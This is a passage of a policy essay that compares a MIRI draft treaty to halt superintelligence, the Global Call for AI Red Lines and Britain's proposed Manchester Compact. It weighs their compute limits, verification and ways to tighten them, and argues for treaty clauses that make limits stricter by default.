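Broad membership need not have this effect. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so most members of an AI treaty would only have to report large clusters of chips and refuse to host prohibited training. Gilligan's argument about separate duties applies well here. The United States and China could agree on strict terms between themselves and then invite other countries to join on lighter ones, though those countries might ask for access to AI services in return for giving up the chance to compete.

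### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Every frontier developer would have to stop training runs above the limit, so the draft easily passes the first part of the test.

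The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, so developers could not get around the ban by improving them. It also restricts research into better training methods, which would otherwise weaken the limit every year.

The draft puts the United States and China in charge and calls for nearly every other country to follow. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military force against a project trying to build superintelligence. These threats would discourage countries from staying out, but many governments would hesitate to sign a treaty that authorises attacks on non-members.

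Verification would rely on monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Inspectors from the United States and China would approve medium-sized training runs in person. A member would have to open a suspected secret site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision would need consensus between the two countries, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Their intelligence services would have to make up for this weakness.

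The draft allows limits to be tightened unusually quickly. The head of its technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, and the change would last 30 days. After that, either of the two powers could veto it. Either could also veto any loosening of the original limits. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

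As written, this is the strongest of the three proposals, but it is also the least likely to be adopted soon. The proposal concedes that the political will does not exist, and both governments have since said they want to compete.

### Red lines and the Manchester Compact

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviors and uses to prohibit, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

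Whether red lines would change developers' behavior depends on where governments draw them. The call suggests building on companies' voluntary commitments and holding every advanced developer to shared thresholds. Copying the existing thresholds would require little change from the leading companies at first, but it would bind the laggards and stop a company from dropping a promise when it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February.

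The call is for limits that outsiders can verify, but it leaves negotiators to decide how to verify them. If governments banned models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission, they would need to agree on a test for that ability, and a developer might learn that its model was banned only after training it. A limit on computation is cruder but easier to check in advance. The call also includes no procedure for changing the limits later.

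Even this petition's organisers gave up some content to gain signatories. They chose not to centre it on extinction because most of the heads of state they wanted would have refused to sign.

Britain's proposal is newer. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the country's G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

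- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Taken literally, the first guardrail might require a developer to hold back its next model, because nobody can yet guarantee that a frontier model will do what people want. If it were only a statement of principle, it would change nothing. The second and third guardrails are more practical. American states already require some incident reports and will require some audits, so their main effect might be to extend these duties to Chinese developers.

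The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Manchester Compact could cover nearly all frontier development. But G20 members have just approved a light-touch framework, and they would have to accept outside checks on their own companies. The announcement does not specify who would choose the experts or whether they could enter a laboratory.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The Manchester Compact could become stricter without a new agreement if it required members to apply those standards as AISI or another body updated them, but not if it only welcomed the standards.

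| | Requires new conduct | Covers the frontier | Allows checking | Can tighten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Yes | Yes, if the United States and China join | Yes, with a veto over surprise inspections | Yes, with the same two vetoes |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Depends on the lines | Intends to | Intends to, by no stated method | No procedure |
| Manchester Compact | Possibly, through reporting and outside checks | Yes, if the G20 agrees | Promised but undefined | Possibly, through standards |

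### Whether to accept a weak agreement first

One argument for starting with a weak agreement is that nothing stronger is available. Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest treaty of all, sketch a gradual route to it that begins with a joint declaration, such as a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Next come secure channels between officials, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two powers then test ways of verifying how chips are used, and only after that accept limits. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but they think it better matches how arms control developed.

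The United States and China have already taken a few of these steps, including the channel they announced in September. Advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next step. It would reveal some commercially sensitive information but would not slow any company down.

Weak steps can also prepare governments for a sudden change of mind. When Gorbachev dropped his conditions in 1987, negotiators could draw on years of work on missiles. If a serious AI accident alarmed both governments, they could act much faster with a tested method of counting chips.

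The main argument against starting with an empty convention is the time it takes to add binding limits. The ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from theirs to the first binding cuts. New AI computing capacity now doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that continued for two and a half years, the world would be adding capacity ten times as fast as today, and inspectors would have far more chips to find. Some losses would also be permanent, because although a government can close a CFC factory, it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

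A weak agreement can also make a stronger one harder to reach, as the biological weapons ban may have done in 2001. When Britain asks for outside checks next year, reluctant G20 members can answer that the group already has a framework on AI.

Governments should probably accept a weak agreement if it creates information or procedures that a stronger one would need and leaves members free to go further. The US–China channel meets both conditions. Governments should refuse an agreement that commits them not to create new institutions or rules, because it would make a later agreement harder and give them nothing in return. A declaration of principles is closer to neutral, and a government that signs one should keep negotiating on the harder questions.

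### Clauses that make tightening likelier

The evidence on deepening suggests that goodwill and regular meetings are not enough. Several clauses would help, and most would cost frontier developers little on the first day:

- Put the numerical limits in an annex that a large majority can change for everyone, as the Montreal Protocol does. The United States and China would probably insist on vetoes, which would make the default more important.
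- Make tightening the default. A limit on training computation could fall to a third of its level each year unless members voted to stop it. If methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, this would only keep the limit as strict as it was at the start.
- Require a review by independent experts at least once a year. Scher and colleagues' draft has a full review every three years, though they accept that this may be too slow.
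- Start reporting large chip clusters and training runs immediately, before any limits apply, so that governments have a baseline and some practice in checking it.
- Restrict chip sales to non-members that exceed the limits, and exempt those that keep to them.
- Let smaller groups of members adopt stricter rules without the consent of the rest.

Negotiators in a hurry may want to postpone these clauses, since they can announce an agreement at a summit without them. Adding the clauses later would require the consent of governments that had grown used to an agreement without them. The default is probably the most valuable of the six, because it would prevent a single reluctant power from stopping the tightening simply by refusing to agree.
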